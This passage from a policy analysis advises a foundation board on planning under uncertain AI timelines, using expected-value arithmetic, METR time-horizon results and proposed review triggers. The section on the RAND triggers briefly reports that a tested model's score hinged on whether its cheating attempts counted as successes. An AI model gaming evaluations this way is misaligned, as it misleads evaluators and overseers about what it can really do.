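Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timelines. Some, such as building expertise, are worth starting now regardless of when AI arrives. Others make sense only if it arrives early, such as strict near-term safety requirements, or only if it arrives late, such as waiting to see what happens to jobs.

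They also match policies to different kinds of evidence. Help for workers can mostly wait for measurable effects, but security measures should be based on what a model can do, even before its release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Support for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

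Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for reassessing a plan: AI completing software projects that last several weeks by itself, or AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines. But they also warn against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to stay hard for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about how much they matter once AI reaches them. A sensible compromise is to make the review automatic but leave the board some freedom in how it responds.

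### What a signal is worth

Suppose the board could pay a team to spend a year studying whether transformative AI will arrive within five years. The team would report "fast" or "slow", and would be right 80% of the time in either case.

At the illustrative 35% chance, the fast branch occurs in 35 of 100 possible futures. The team correctly reports "fast" in 28 of those 35, and wrongly reports it in 13 of the 65 slow ones. A "fast" report is therefore right in 28 of 41 cases, which raises the chance of the fast branch to 68%. A "slow" report is wrong in 7 of 59 cases, which lowers the chance to 12%.

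Either report would change the plan. At 68%, Sprint has an expected value of 75.3, against 58.7 for Staged. At 12%, Build has an expected value of 68.2, against 56.5 for Staged. Before the board knows which report it will get, the expected value of its decision is 0.41 × 75.3 + 0.59 × 68.2, or 71.1. Without the signal, its best option is Staged, at 57.4, so the signal is worth 13.7 points.

| How often the signal is right | Chance of the fast branch after "fast" | Chance of the fast branch after "slow" | Expected value | Gain |
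|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 31% | 57.4 | 0 |
| 60% | 45% | 26% | 58.2 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 56% | 19% | 64.4 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 68% | 12% | 71.1 | 13.7 |
| 90% | 83% | 6% | 77.7 | 20.3 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 84.4 | 27.0 |

A signal that is right 55% of the time would not help the board, which would choose Staged whatever the signal showed. Even knowing the branch for certain would add only 27 points to the expected score.

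Waiting for the 80% signal is worthwhile only if the delay lowers the average yield by less than 13.7 points. Suppose a year's delay lowered Sprint's yield in the fast branch from 100 to 80 and changed nothing else. There is a 28% chance that the future is fast and the board chooses Sprint, so the delay would lower the average yield by 5.6 points, and waiting would still be worthwhile. If the delay lowered every plan's yield by 15 points, the board should act without the signal. If the board does wait, it can spend the year on preparations that help in every branch.

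About half of the signal's value depends on the foundation being able to choose Sprint after a "fast" report. If it hired too slowly to do that, it would have to fall back on Staged, and the expected value would be 64.3 instead of 71.1. The board should therefore be willing to give up as much as 6.8 points to keep Sprint available.

### Which evidence separates the branches

An observation is useful if it is much more likely in one branch than in the other. To update, the board multiplies the odds of the fast branch (35 to 65) by the ratio of those two likelihoods. For a "fast" report from the team, the ratio is 80/20, or 4, which raises the odds to 140 to 65, a probability of about 68%. The table applies the same arithmetic to other observations, using illustrative figures. The market correction comes from the earlier table of four branches.

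| Observation | Likelihood in the fast branch | Likelihood in the slow branch | Chance of the fast branch if it happens | Chance of the fast branch if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team reports "fast" | 80% | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| AI reaches a milestone that it would probably reach anyway | 95% | 80% | 39% | 12% |
| AI makes a breakthrough that would be rare in either branch | 20% | 2% | 84% | 31% |
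| A market correction comes within five years | 29% | 40% | 28% | 39% |

The board learns little when AI reaches the expected milestone, but a miss would lower the chance of the fast branch as much as a "slow" report does. Planners who record only the milestones AI reaches will overlook the misses, which are some of their best evidence.

A market correction hardly affects the choice of plan. The board would stay with Staged if it knew that no correction was coming, and Build would beat Staged by only about half a point if it knew that one was. Knowing in advance whether there will be a correction is worth 0.2 points, compared with 27 for knowing whether AI will be fast. A milder fall in share prices is even weaker evidence, especially one like November's, which followed an election and worries about building permits. The board should watch the markets mainly because a crash could reduce its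 own funds.

Tests of judgement could distinguish the branches much better, because it is unclear how far AI's gains in mathematics and coding carry over to work that nobody can score quickly, such as choosing a research direction. METR's November update included such tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If METR began to use AI-designed tests, that would be stronger evidence for the fast branch than another doubling in the length of coding tasks that models can complete.

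### A forecast that came true in three weeks

A single result can matter little, as one forecast by the LEAP panel shows. The panel predicted METR's "80% time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that METR expects a model to complete 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon isn't how long AI can work unattended. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and the human times come from people with little prior knowledge of the project.

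When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By October, METR had still not published an 80% figure for a newer frontier model, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But the best models now available would very probably exceed 3.4 hours, since the later Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of the preview on METR's hardest software tasks.

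The panel had in effect predicted a slowdown. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months, it would have grown from 1.5 hours in April to about six hours by the end of December. The May result therefore gives anyone who expected the trend to continue little reason to change their forecast, but it gives someone who shared the panel's view more reason to.

The measurement is also too rough for the gap between 3.1 and 3.4 hours to be meaningful. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting its curve could as much as double the 80% horizons of recent models. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied several assumptions about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could raise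 or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

If the board decides that the May result was one and a half times as likely in the fast branch as in the slow one, the chance of the fast branch would rise from 35% to 45%, just below the 46% at which Sprint becomes the best plan. Even that ratio seems high, because task lengths could keep doubling for some time in the slow branch too.

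A published forecast range makes it easier to judge how surprising a result is. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March, METR's estimate for the best model was about 12 hours, up from five in January. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast was much too conservative, but warned that the model's actual horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

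### Has AI met the RAND triggers?

Whether AI has met the trigger for multiweek software projects depends on how testers score cheating. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours, so the model fell far short of the trigger under the first rule and easily passed it under the second. METR also considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, which is far below the higher figure.

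Evidence from real work suggests that AI hasn't met the trigger reliably. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended task it chose poor measures of success. Newer models are stronger, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six of them on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with AI companies' internal figures. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

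The second trigger may be closer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

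Automating half of research doesn't necessarily double its pace. The pace would double if AI instantly did the work that had taken half of researchers' time and the rest took as long as before. But if AI instantly did 80% of the tasks and those had taken only 20% of researchers' time, the pace would rise by just 25%. The RAND trigger is ambiguous because it could refer to a share of tasks, time or results. In a separate evaluation from September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but full automation is a much higher standard than half.

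A board that had adopted these triggers should hold its review now, because arguing over whether AI has crossed the second threshold would take longer than the review when the evidence is this close. If the board had given the fast branch a 35% probability before METR's report and thought the findings twice as likely in that branch as in the others, it would raise the probability to 52% and switch to Sprint. If it thought them only one and a half times as likely, it would raise the probability to 45% and stay with Staged. The board should therefore spend its time on how much more likely the findings are in the fast branch than in the others.

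Reviewers should also ask what the findings are evidence of. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson updates strongly towards AI automating its own research soon, but only moderately towards an "intelligence explosion", in which progress then keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A doubled pace is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, but such a shortage could still limit progress later.

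### Deciding who decides

Anthropic's own trigger shows why it matters who judges the evidence. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

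In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. No existing method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a threshold that depends on the difference lets the company decide whether it has been crossed. It would be better to start the review when an outside evaluator thinks there is an even chance that the company has crossed the threshold.

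The foundation could write down its triggers like this:

| Observation | Who judges it | What follows | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators think it at least 50% likely that AI has doubled the pace of research at two developers | An adviser with no stake in an AI company | The reserve moves to early-arrival work unless the board votes against it | 30 days |
| AI completes, without help or cheating, at least half of a private set of projects that take people three weeks | A testing organisation that keeps the projects secret | The board reviews its probabilities and its plan | 30 days |
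| AI progress slows for 18 months although computing power keeps growing | The same adviser | The board considers moving the reserve to long-term projects | 90 days |
| The foundation's assets fall by 40% | The finance director | The foundation makes no new long-term commitments until the board meets | 14 days |

The first trigger has a default response because the board may otherwise still be arguing when the time to act has passed. The other triggers start a discussion because the right response depends on things the board can't foresee.

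The board also needs regular reviews, perhaps every three or six months, to catch changes it didn't think to list. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. In that case, the most important decisions may come before any of the evidence is clear, which is another reason to start the useful preparations now.

At each review, the board should account for the time that has passed. If two years go by without transformative AI and the yearly chance stays at 8.3%, the chance over the remaining three years is only 23%. A board that kept its original deadline would then lean towards Build. If it looked five years ahead from the new date, the chance would still be 35%. The board should decide at the start whether to keep a fixed deadline or look five years ahead at each review. Otherwise, it may mistake a drop caused only by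 the passage of time for new evidence about AI.

### How updating goes wrong

Toby Ord argues in the Forethought essay that uncertainty about timelines will probably last until transformative AI arrives, when it will be too late for all but "knee-jerk responses". Even if the foundation could become certain by waiting longer, the wait would be worthwhile only if the extra delay lost it fewer than 13.3 points, the further gain from moving from the 80% signal to perfect knowledge.

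Others may use the uncertainty as an excuse to pick the date they prefer, like the mayor in Ord's volcano comparison. A board can guard against this by asking members to write down their probabilities before anyone discusses the plans. Otherwise, members who want Sprint may let that preference push their estimate of early arrival above 46%.

The board also loses points by reacting to every new model. If its estimate of the chance of the fast branch moved back and forth between 44% and 48%, the best plan would keep changing between Staged and Sprint, though neither would ever be more than 1.5 points ahead. If the board loses three points with each switch, it should move from Staged to Sprint only when that chance is above 50%.

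After AI reaches a threshold, people often decide that the threshold was the wrong one. Sometimes they are right, as when a model cheated or was trained on the test questions. The board can allow for this by recording beforehand which objections would count, holding the review even if someone raises one, and agreeing on a replacement threshold before the next results come out. The board should be suspicious of any objection that nobody raised until AI had reached the threshold.

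Finally, people may dismiss a forecast because a year associated with it has passed. Ord fears this will happen to the scenario *AI 2027*. Suppose one forecaster gives a 15% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2027 and another gives 2%, and the board considers them equally credible. If 2027 ends without it, the board should lower its confidence in the first forecaster only from 50% to 46%.

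The scenario's intermediate predictions are a better test, and so far the results are mixed. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a doubled pace of AI research puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the task lengths the scenario implies at 80% success are more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google see in their own work. Both can be right if AI is speeding up well-defined research tasks much faster than it is learning to do messy ones.
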